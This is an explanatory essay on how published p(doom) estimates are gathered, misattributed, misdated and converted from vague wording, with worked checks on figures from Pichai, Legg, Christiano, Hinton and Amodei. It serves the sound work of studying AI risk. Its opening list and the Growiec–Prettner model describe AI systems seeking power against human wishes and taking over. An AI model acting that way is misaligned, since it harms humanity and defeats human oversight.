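1. People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that avoid seeking power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe enough to use (40%).
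4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. A sceptic might reject the second step and an optimist might reject the third, but neither could tell from the 5% alone where they disagree with him. He raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year.

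Heninger's page is labelled an early draft and was last edited in December 2023. It still lists a 2019 figure as Christiano's latest, although he published his detailed estimates seven months before that edit.

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* is part of a campaign to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems, and it ends with an appeal to join. It ranks estimates from 22 named people and four survey groups from highest to lowest. For comparison, it also includes the risk of dying from other causes, such as a gunshot wound to the chest or a year of weekly BASE jumps. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (about 17%) is listed just below Amodei's estimate. Ten pulls (about 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time) are listed between Yudkowsky's and Hendrycks's. These comparisons make the percentages easier to grasp, but they also make a guess about the future look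 as well established as the odds in Russian roulette.

PauseAI links each percentage to its source, but it doesn't date the entries, and some job titles are old. Lina Khan, for example, is still listed as head of the US Federal Trade Commission. PauseAI also ranks machine learning researchers as a group by their mean answer and mentions the median of 5% to 10% only in a note. They would rank below Buterin if the list used a median of 5%.

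Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart made to accompany a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. They group people by how they reason about controlling AI, from those who think outside controls are sufficient to those who think alignment is unsolvable. A marker identifies anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI. The grouping is useful because two people can both say 20% for opposite reasons. But it requires more judgement than listing percentages, because two careful readers might put the same interview in different groups, while anyone can check a percentage against the interview.

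| List | Who is on it | What an entry contains | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aird's database | anyone with a numerical estimate of an extreme risk | the estimate and details of what it covers | by Aird, with readers' suggestions |
| AI Impacts | 15 people working on AI safety | year, exact event, probability, source, whether it is the latest | last edited in December 2023 |
| PauseAI | 22 people and four survey groups | job, percentage with a link, sometimes a comment | no dates on entries |
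| Wikipedia's table | 39 people, with no stated rule for inclusion | percentage, description, source, usually a date, sometimes a footnote | by any editor, at any time |
| Simon Fraser University | researchers, industry leaders and public intellectuals | point or range, type of reasoning, conflict of interest | made to accompany a book |

A list can consist of quotations instead of numbers. One example is *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. It includes Christiano's 20% and 46%, each with the event it refers to. It also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gives no figure of his own in the passage quoted but says that company leaders themselves see a significant probability of extinction. This format avoids turning words into percentages, but readers can't rank the entries or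 calculate a median.

### Wikipedia's table in December 2026

Wikipedia's table listed 39 people on 5 December 2026. They included researchers, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and leaders of AI companies, such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The table also included the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the election forecaster Nate Silver, Khan, and the live streamer Destiny. A median of all 39 would therefore describe people who are prominent in the public debate about AI rather than AI researchers or executives.

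Only 16 of the 39 rows contain a single number. The others have a range, a bound or, in Hinton's case, both. Thirteen rows have footnotes, many about the event, the time limit or a condition. Geoffrey Irving's 50%, for instance, is conditional on someone creating superintelligence. For most of the other rows, readers have to open the source to find out what the person meant.

Nine rows have no date. Of the 30 dated rows, five are dated 2026 and 14 are dated 2024 or earlier. The date column is an improvement, since the article, *P(doom)*, had none as recently as March 2026. However, the date for Shane Legg of Google DeepMind is the day an editor looked up an answer he gave in 2011.

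Two estimates from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, show why the missing details matter. He gave 2% in 2023, according to AI Impacts, and Wikipedia's table listed him at 5% to 50% in October 2026. The increase doesn't prove that he became more worried, though he may well have, because the two figures cover different outcomes. The first was for the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction. The second depends on the definition of doom and covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays some causal role.

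Wikipedia's table has no row for anyone who declined to give a number. Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, have rows because they answered in words and an editor entered ">0%" for each. Altman had called the risk "big enough to take seriously". If he had said that nobody can know, he would probably be missing from the table, and readers could not tell that an interviewer had asked him.

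### Being asked, answering, being quoted and being noticed

A person's estimate reaches a list only if they volunteer it or answer when an interviewer asks, someone publishes it, and the compiler finds it. People drop out at each stage, and those who worry about AI may drop out less often.

A small bias at each stage adds up quickly. Suppose 160 experts are worried about AI and 1,280 are not. If half of the worried experts but only a quarter of the others get through each of four stages, the final list will have ten worried people and five unworried ones. The median would then be a worried person's answer, even though eight out of nine experts aren't worried. Nobody has measured the real rates, and they would differ from list to list.

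Who gets asked depends heavily on a few interviewers. At least 15 of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table gave their figures in podcasts, videos or recorded question sessions. Four of the 15 (Buterin, Destiny, Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud) were guests on *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, argues that the risk is high and regularly asks guests for their p(doom). The podcaster Lex Fridman is listed because he mentioned his own estimate of 10% while interviewing Sundar Pichai of Google, who is not listed.

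Sceptics are less likely to be invited onto AI safety podcasts, and less likely to give a number if they are. *p doom ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask* collects figures from such podcasts, and its compiler conceded both points after a reader objected to the title. LeCun, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and others who reject the framing rarely appear on those shows. When they do, the compiler wrote, they are "pushing back on the premise rather than giving a number". The 10% in the title was the lowest figure in that set of podcasts, and the compiler asked readers for episodes with guests below 5%.

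Journalists choose people to quote who suit the story, so for a story about a warning they look for others who are worried, as Zeteo did in September. Compilers notice some sources more easily than others. Nearly everything cited in Wikipedia's table is in English, and none of the descriptions of the 39 people mentions a Chinese AI company, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

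The bias may also favour low numbers. If Coxon is right that executives soften their wording, a list could understate executives' concern while overstating that of researchers in general. A compiler can't correct for both errors without knowing how many people each group lost at each stage.

### Asking people directly

A compiler could avoid much of this by choosing the people first, sending them all the same question and publishing every outcome, including refusals and failures to reply. No compiler of the five lists reports doing this. As of early December 2026, no journalist, legislator or research group seems to have published such a survey on p(doom) either.

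The main benefit of writing to people directly would be knowing how many were asked. Suppose a newspaper wrote to 60 researchers and executives, and 18 gave a figure, 12 declined and 30 didn't reply. A list compiled from the same people's public statements would have 18 rows and leave out the other 42 people. To make the results useful, the newspaper would also have to publish the exact wording of the question, say whether each reply came from the person or a press office, and explain which replies it counted in the median. It might still get more cautious answers than an anonymous survey, because everyone would be replying on the record.

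Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) comes closest to a p(doom) survey of company leaders, but it covers a different question. It reports that Axios journalists privately ask nearly every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. Asking everyone the same question makes the answers easier to compare than remarks from unrelated interviews. But the article gives no names or count, and doesn't record whether anyone declined to answer. The answers also aren't probabilities, and the journalists add that the pathogen scenario isn't likely.

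Shapira repeatedly asks a similar question in public, so viewers can at least see who avoids it. By his rough estimate, more than a third of his guests either argue about what probabilities mean or give a figure he considers absurdly confident, such as 0.1%. Those figures can go straight into a table, but an argument about probability usually can't. Readers of an anonymous survey couldn't identify either group. Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey, for example, and the public knows this only because he told Scientific American.

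### When lists become research data

Researchers use these lists because they are convenient. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took values from PauseAI's list to illustrate an economic model of AI risk. Their model has four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives within a given period. If it does, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the main decisions in society. If that happens, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Finally, p₄ is the chance that an AI which starts with good goals can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful. There are two routes to catastrophe, and the formula adds them together:

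p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner then chose values that roughly reproduce each person's published figure. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%, which they matched to Bengio's 20%. For Amodei's 10% to 25%, they used 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. The totals are almost the same, but the first set of values means there is an even chance that such AI doesn't arrive in time, while the second means it certainly arrives but probably doesn't take over.

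One published percentage can't determine four unknown values, because many other combinations would fit it equally well. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and warn readers not to attribute their values to the people named. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. Carlsmith's six steps are closely related, however, and might have been a better starting point than a single total.

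The model also covers only takeovers by AI, not deliberate misuse by people, while the figures it uses include both. Amodei's 10% to 25% explicitly includes misuse, and Bengio reached his 20% partly by considering that humans might turn the technology against humanity. Either man's estimate of takeover risk alone could therefore be well below the figure in the model. This barely affects the paper's main conclusion, that even a small risk of extinction would justify large spending on safety. It would matter much more if someone used the same table to argue about how large the risk is.

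Other publications reprint only a few entries, and the selection can skew the picture further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists six people from Wikipedia's table, four of them with estimates of 50% or more. In the December 2026 table, only 13 of the 39 people have estimates entirely in that range. The paper also describes the table as a list of estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but many of the people on it meant something broader. For example, the paper's own entry for Amodei mentions intentional misuse.

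*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that cites both Wikipedia and PauseAI, describes estimates from effectively zero to near certainty. The five people it names all have estimates of 46% or higher. It warns about differing definitions and missing time limits, but anyone who skimmed the five names would think expert estimates were far higher than the survey median of 5%.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage gives a personal hunch the authority of science. Repetition can add to that effect, because a figure that appears in several places looks independently confirmed. Of the 22 people on PauseAI's list, 18 are also in Wikipedia's table, and the lists sometimes draw on each other directly. In March 2024 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted on X that he was "at 99.999999%" and linked to PauseAI's list. Wikipedia's table now cites that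 post for the top of his range.

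## Checking that a figure is what the person said

Because lists copy from one another, comparing them is no check on a figure. The compiler has to go back to the moment when the person gave the figure and work through seven steps:

1. Find the original recording or text. A news story isn't enough, even if it has quotation marks.
2. Confirm who is speaking, since the number may be the interviewer's.
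3. Read the question as well as the answer.
4. Write down the event, the time span and any condition, in the speaker's own words.
5. Write down the date on which the person spoke, which may be years before the date of the list entry.
6. Look for later statements by the same person.
7. Send the person the entry and ask whether it is right and still current.

The first three steps can remove an entry altogether, and there is no point in dating an estimate that nobody made.

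### A number that belonged to the interviewer

The forum post that collected estimates from AI safety podcasts credits Sundar Pichai with about 10%, but the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows that Pichai never gave a number. About 44 minutes into the June 2025 interview, Fridman describes p(doom) as the chance that very advanced AI destroys human civilisation, gives his own estimate of about 10% and asks for Pichai's.

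He argues instead that humanity as a whole is very hard to organise, but that if p(doom) really were high, everyone would at some point unite to bring it down. He therefore calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and himself optimistic. This verbal answer describes two different quantities, the danger before people react to it and the danger that remains once they have. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for much the same reason. The same high figure may come from someone who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or from someone who thinks it could but won't.

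Pichai's answer also changes when someone shortens it. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) includes his view that the underlying risk is high but omits his faith that humanity will rise to meet it. A compiler who relied on that story would record him as more worried than his full answer suggests.

The forum post's author had built a tool for searching 392 podcast episodes. A search for "p(doom)" in this episode would find a passage containing "10%", listed under Pichai's name because he was the guest. This is only a guess at how the mistake happened, but anyone who gathers figures by searching transcripts is likely to make the same one.

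Transcripts also have errors. This one has an inaudible gap in Fridman's follow-up remarks on p(doom), and later it splits the word "It's", giving the "I" to Pichai and the rest to Fridman. The same kind of mistake could attribute a percentage to the wrong speaker, so the compiler should check important numbers against the recording.

Colleagues are also unreliable sources. In a 2024 question session, Hinton said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was 99.999% confident of disaster. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects this and calls that much confidence "insane".

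### An answer from 2011

Shane Legg's estimate of roughly 5% to 50%, which Wikipedia's table dates to 2025, comes from an emailed interview for LessWrong in 2011. TIME also dates the interview to 2011. This second source is useful because readers can misdate the interview from its page, where a comment quotes something Legg wrote months later, on 31 December 2011.

The table leaves out more than the date. In the original, the interviewer asked Legg for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

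So the figure covers one year and is conditional on people having built the AI badly. If Legg thought there was a 50% chance of their doing so, and saw no such danger from well-built AI, his unconditional range would be 2.5% to 25%.

The questionnaire could also mislead a compiler because it defined "negative" consequences as human extinction and "extremely negative" consequences as human suffering. Legg called prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". A compiler who skimmed the page for his view of "extremely negative consequences" would mistake his answer about suffering for his answer about extinction.

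In the same interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he had first made more than two decades earlier. His consistency about when AI will arrive is weak evidence that he still holds his 2011 estimate of the risk. Unless the compiler finds a later figure, the accurate entry is "5% to 50% (2011)", with the one-year window and the condition beside it.

### Two people at 10% to 90%

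Wikipedia's table lists a range of 10% to 90% for both Jan Leike of Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, but only Leike gave that range as his own estimate.

If Anyone Builds It reprints Leike's exchange from 2023. The interviewer said he hadn't tried to pin down his own p(doom) but guessed it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." The entry is therefore correct, although the interviewer proposed the range and Leike might have given a narrower one if he had spoken first.

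Karnofsky's range comes from an August 2022 essay on how to align transformative AI if someone developed it very soon. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone highly confident that an AI takeover would or would not happen, by which he meant odds under 10% or over 90%. He was describing which opinions he finds overconfident. His own estimate presumably lies between 10% and 90%, but the remark is as consistent with 12% as with 88%, and it assumes that the AI arrives soon.

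A Wikipedia footnote quotes his sentence, so a careful reader can work this out. But anyone who copies the percentage column into a spreadsheet loses the footnote and gets two identical rows.

### Which event the number refers to

In a 2023 podcast, Paul Christiano spoke of "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. He also gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that ends with many or most humans dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported both figures but put the 50% in its headline.

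Christiano published his itemised estimates that April partly because he had seen people misinterpret the numbers from a podcast. The 50% roughly matches his 46% for an irreversibly bad future, not his 20% for most humans dying. Wikipedia's table has 50% in the main column and explains the rest in a footnote, which gives the 20% as the probability of "human extinction" rather than of most humans dying. When a reader asked what "most" meant, he said more than half of humanity, and he conceded that he had been imprecise in treating such a disaster as about as likely as extinction. His estimate for literal extinction in that period can't be higher than 20%, but he didn't give one separately.

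Whether the 50% is an error depends on what the list counts as doom. If it counts any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, 46% is the right entry for Christiano, and Hubinger's figure doesn't belong because it covers only extinction. Putting both figures in one column labeled as the risk of extinction is a mistake.

Sometimes a figure is for a different event than its entry suggests. An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". Off the top of her head, she said about 20%. That could mean a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, or equally a 40% chance of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, with an even chance that she is among the dead. If Anyone Builds It prints the question above her answer, so readers can see that the figure is for her own death.

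Time spans are misreported just as easily. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so her version assigns the same risk to less than half the time. She may have been thinking of the deadline in Coxon's post.

A later statement can also lack a number. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die" if that happens. This sounds more alarming than his 2023 estimate of 22% for a takeover because it is conditional on poor alignment, whereas the estimate allowed for efforts to avoid the problem. A compiler should add the new remark to his entry and leave the old percentages unchanged.

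### Hinton's two answers

Geoffrey Hinton gave both of his figures in one reply during the 2024 question session at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He offered 10% to 20% as a figure that took into account the opinions of everyone he knew.

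Wikipedia's table includes both of Hinton's figures, above 50% and 10% to 20%. The If Anyone Builds It page quotes only the figure above 50%, dated 2024, and the Scribner page gives only 10% to 20%, introduced with the words "more recently". Both pages quote him correctly, but a reader who saw only those two would conclude that Hinton had become much less worried, when he held both views at once.

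Which figure belongs in a list depends on what the list is for. Someone who wants Hinton's best forecast should take 10% to 20%, because that range reflects the weight he gives to other people's opinions. But such adjustments can distort a median that pools many people's judgements. Suppose five experts' own impressions are 5%, 10%, 60%, 70% and 80%, with a median of 60%. If the three most worried experts defer to everyone else and each say 15%, the list becomes 5%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 15%, and its median falls to 15%. Even though all five answered honestly, readers of the published figures couldn't tell that most of the group, going by their own impressions, thought catastrophe more likely than not.

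The remedy is to ask for both numbers and keep them in separate columns. Few people have given both in public, so a compiler will usually have only one number and no way to know which kind it is.

### Whether Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei has answered versions of this question for at least three years. In July 2023 he put the chance of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023). In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Someone with only those two sources would conclude that his estimate had risen.

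A third source makes that doubtful. In June 2026, according to a published summary of his Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei reaffirmed a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational collapse. The 25% he gave Axios may therefore have been only the top of his usual range. A compiler should listen to the moment cited in the summary, an hour and five minutes into the interview, because "reaffirmed" could mean that Amodei volunteered the range or that he agreed when someone quoted it to him.

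"Going wrong", "really, really badly" and "civilisational collapse" also describe different events, and none of them has to mean extinction. In the 2025 conversation, the interviewer asked Amodei for his "(p)doom number", and he said he hated the term before answering. In the Axios article, the reporter, not Amodei, defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Together with his 25% for "really, really badly", that adds up to 100% and leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

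The first step matters even when an entry has a link. Wikipedia's table gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and cites the Axios story, which contains only the 25%. The range seems to be right, but a reader can't confirm it from that story. Axios used the range in one story and 25% in another during the week of Coxon's resignation.

### What the errors do to a median

Hinton's slip about Yudkowsky wouldn't change a median, because 95% and 99.999% are both at the top of any list. But when the list is short, an error can change the median a good deal if it affects a figure near the middle or moves a figure from one side of the median to the other.

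This example includes only the six people whose entries needed correcting and, for illustration, uses the midpoint of each range. Before checking, the figures are 10%, 15%, 25%, 27.5%, 50% and 50%, with a median of 26.25%. The table shows how the median changes if the compiler corrects only one of the six entries.

| Person | Before the check | After the check | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | 10% | no number | 27.5% |
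| Legg | 5% to 50% | left out as too old | 25% |
| Karnofsky | 10% to 90% | no estimate of his own | 25% |
| Christiano | 50% | 20% for most humans dying | 22.5% |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | more than 50%, his own impression | 38.75% |
| Amodei | 25% | 10% to 25% | 22.5% |

Making all six changes leaves three people and a median of 20%. If the compiler keeps Hinton's 10% to 20% instead, the median is 17.5%. It stays at 17.5% even if Christiano's entry is 46%, because his is the highest of the three either way.

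Losing half the list is a bigger change than the drop in the median, because six people looked like the start of a dataset and three are too few to summarise. These entries were chosen because each has a known problem, so they don't show how common errors are in a full list, or that checking generally lowers a median. Removing a false 10% for Pichai raises the median, and so does using Hinton's own impression.

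Treating an old figure as current can bias the median, and the direction of the error is especially hard to predict because it depends on how people's views have changed. If most people on a list had become more worried since they last gave a figure, the median would be too low, and a compiler could find that out only by asking them again.

### Asking the person

Last, the compiler should send the person the exact entry, including the event, time span, condition and date, and ask whether it was accurate when they gave the figure and whether it still is. This step is the most likely to catch a misunderstanding. If the entry is no longer accurate, the compiler should add the new figure beside the old one, with its own date. If nobody replies, the entry can stay, marked as unconfirmed.

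A person asked to confirm an old remark may want to soften it, and a press office almost certainly will. This is a reason to keep the original quotation whatever they reply.

Some people specify what their figures mean without being asked. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander collected his views on AI after a dispute with someone who had misread them. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs before giving any dates for it. The software engineer known as 15 posted a p(doom) of "<1%" in September 2026 and the next day used one extra sentence to restate it as the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI, which needs no interpretation.

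### What a check can't settle

A check can establish that a person said something, when they said it, and what they were responding to, but not whether they believe it. Hubinger's post was authentic, but some readers took it for marketing and others for a confession.

Amodei's range is a harder case because it suits his position. A risk of 10% to 25% is high enough to make a safety-minded AI company seem necessary and perhaps low enough to make running one seem defensible. He said in the Bloomberg interview that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. This doesn't show that he is insincere, since someone who believed the risk was 15% might well start such a company and say the same things.

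Sacrifices are somewhat better evidence of a person's beliefs than repeated statements. According to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that withholding the Mythos model from public release because of its hacking abilities had hurt the company commercially. That suggests real concern about something, though not necessarily extinction, and we can't tell from it whether his p(doom) is 10% or 25%.

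A survey avoids most of the errors in this section because the organisers write to known addresses and control the wording, and nobody can mistake the interviewer's number for the respondent's. But anonymity usually prevents anyone from checking individual answers. A reader can catch Wikipedia's mistake about Legg in five minutes, but if one of the 655 researchers who answered the 100-year question in 2023 typed 50 when they meant 5, or had a different disaster in mind, no outsider could find the answer and ask about it.

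## Turning ranges, bounds and vague words into data

Wikipedia's table records both Sam Altman's "big enough to take seriously" and Demis Hassabis's "worth researching really carefully" as ">0%". Anyone compiling estimates has to make a similar decision for every answer that isn't a single number.

### What four entries add and lose

The entry ">0%" is technically accurate, since neither man would talk that way about a risk of zero, but it gives almost no information. It fits both one in a billion and 99%, and rules out only zero, the figure given for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

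Altman's original words, "big enough to take seriously," also conveyed a view about what people should do. How big a risk must be to deserve attention depends on the stakes, and someone could reasonably take a 0.1% chance of extinction seriously. Most listeners would guess that Altman doesn't privately believe 90%, because the phrase would then be a bizarre understatement. This suggests an upper limit, but a compiler can't tell where it is.

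The coding also makes it look as if Altman gave a number. An editor supplied his ">0%", whereas Evan Hubinger typed ">10%" himself, and only a footnote shows the difference.

Yann LeCun's entry is "<0.01%", and its footnote quotes his comparison, "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". A common estimate for extinction by asteroid is under one in a million per century, or 0.0001%, which is a hundred times lower than the ceiling in the table. Both ceilings can be true, but LeCun gave neither number in that remark. His other comparison, with a nuclear holocaust, is even harder to convert. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, while nuclear experts put it at about 3%. The nuclear comparison would therefore give ceilings about forty times apart, depending on which group's estimate the compiler uses.

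The software engineer Grady Booch said his p(doom) was equivalent to the probability that all the oxygen in his room moves to a corner and suffocates him. The table lists this as "c. 0%". A room holds roughly 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and the chance of finding all of them in even one half of it is one half raised to that power, so zero is closer than any nonzero percentage a person could type out. But the entry loses the mockery in Booch's answer, which was probably more a rejection of the question than an estimate.

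The exact values entered for LeCun and Booch don't affect the median, because both stay at the bottom of the ranking whether the compiler writes 0.01%, 0.0001% or 0. Altman and Hassabis could belong anywhere in the ranking, so the values entered for them could change the median.

### How people read probability words

People can mean very different numbers by the same phrase, which makes it hard to improve on ">0%" by entering the number a phrase usually stands for. In 1951 an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility", a phrase much like Altman's. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent answered that he personally had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent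 then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. They first tried assigning odds to eleven phrases, but decided the distinctions were far too fine and started again from the numbers, with only five steps. "Almost certain" became 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" became 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%.

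The lower end of this scale suits p(doom) badly because it has no phrase for anything between 12% and 20%. Lina Khan's 15% falls in that gap, as does most of the range that Hinton and Elon Musk give. Kent also defines "unlikely" inconsistently. He lists it as a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, but says elsewhere in the essay that it means about 25%.

His treatment of "possible" is more useful here. He wanted analysts to use the word, with no adjective in front of it, only for events that are neither certain nor impossible and for which they can't give any odds. An answer of ">0%" means the same thing. A compiler could record the answers from Altman and Hassabis as "possible, no odds given", so that they don't look like measurements.

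Kent never got his table adopted as a standard, and some colleagues laughed at it. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed usage and found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, went further and published definitions for its terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers followed those definitions. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had intended in each. The panel defined "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers read it as less than 70%. It defined "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but volunteers whose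 sentences gave only the words put it at 33% at the median. About half of those volunteers could open the official definitions with one click.

That 33% is probably too high to use as a general guide. The researchers had rewritten some sentences to balance the terms, and one of the rewritten sentences, which said heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent, is easy to misread. But other results also show readers giving estimates closer to the middle of the scale. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very likely" to mean 62% on average. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Only 27% of some 10,000 people read the terms as the panel intended, according to FERN's *Climate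 change report undercut by cloudy language*, and supplying the numbers raised that to just 40%.

A gentler set of translations appears in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which averages human answers from several earlier studies.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reader in 2009, words only | Average over several studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 85% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 20% |
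| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 12% |

Even the averages in the last column would distort a list of p(doom) figures. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%. If that person had told a journalist "very unlikely" instead, and a compiler had converted it using these averages, the list would show 12%, more than double. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely". The nearest phrases in the data, "quite unlikely" and "fairly unlikely", both average about 25%, so he would rank above Yoshua Bengio, who is worried and said 20%.

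A limitation of these studies is that they mostly concern ordinary events or weather, where 12% is a small chance. Budescu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people read the same word differently depending on how severe the event is, and it's hard to think of a more severe event than this one. Polls with verbal answers have the same problem. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of a public sample thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. If "somewhat likely" means more than 55%, the median p(doom) of that sample was not far below 50%. Members of the public who had to give a number in the Persuasion Tournament had a median of 2%. The poll set no deadline and the tournament's was 2100, which probably explains some of the gap. The verbal scale probably explains much of the rest.

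The newest large dataset shows a similar pattern. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on 19 common phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread, although British officials define it as 40% to 50%. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase* that he removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, to catch people who had read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". People took the quiz because it interested them, so the exact spreads may not hold for everyone.

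An average can also hide a split in what people mean. "Possible" has a human mean of about 37%, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes that some people mean something near zero and others something near 50%. A compiler who enters 37% therefore records a number that few speakers intend. Asking a chatbot to convert the word doesn't help much, since the 19 language models tested in the paper averaged 51% for "possible" and also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely".

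Two phrases can also imply the same probability but convey different messages. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people saw less scientific agreement behind an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability". Someone who says there is a small chance that AI kills everyone is usually giving a warning, while someone who calls it unlikely is usually offering reassurance. Recording both answers as 10% would lose this difference.

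It is better to get a number when someone gives an estimate. Budescu (2016) urged the IPCC to print a range beside each term, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found that numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and that both worked better than words alone. For past remarks, the compiler should keep the quotation and leave the percentage blank or fully open.

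### When 50% means "I don't know"

A number can be vague too, especially 50%. Surveys that let people write any percentage often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this excess disappeared when they gave people a scale with the numbers marked on it. Their explanation is that people think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech can mean "no idea", and then write it down as 50%.

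In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Estimates from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to age and illness, so they contained less information about those people's real prospects.

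Answering 50% to mean "I don't know" was more common among people with less education and weaker number skills, so AI researchers may do this less, but some may still do it. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) develops two corrections and applies them to answers from experts in groundwater pollution. Both estimate how many 50s there would have been on a marked scale and spread the surplus over other values. This can correct the overall distribution of a survey, but it can't identify which people meant "I don't know", so it doesn't help with a list of estimates from named people.

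However, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, found that people who first answered 0, 50 or 100 were no vaguer than the rest. They asked older Americans for their chance of developing dementia, then asked whether the number was exact and, if not, whether they had a range in mind. Nearly half had a range, and the median range was 20 points wide. So a 50% answer justifies asking a follow-up question, but not discarding the answer.

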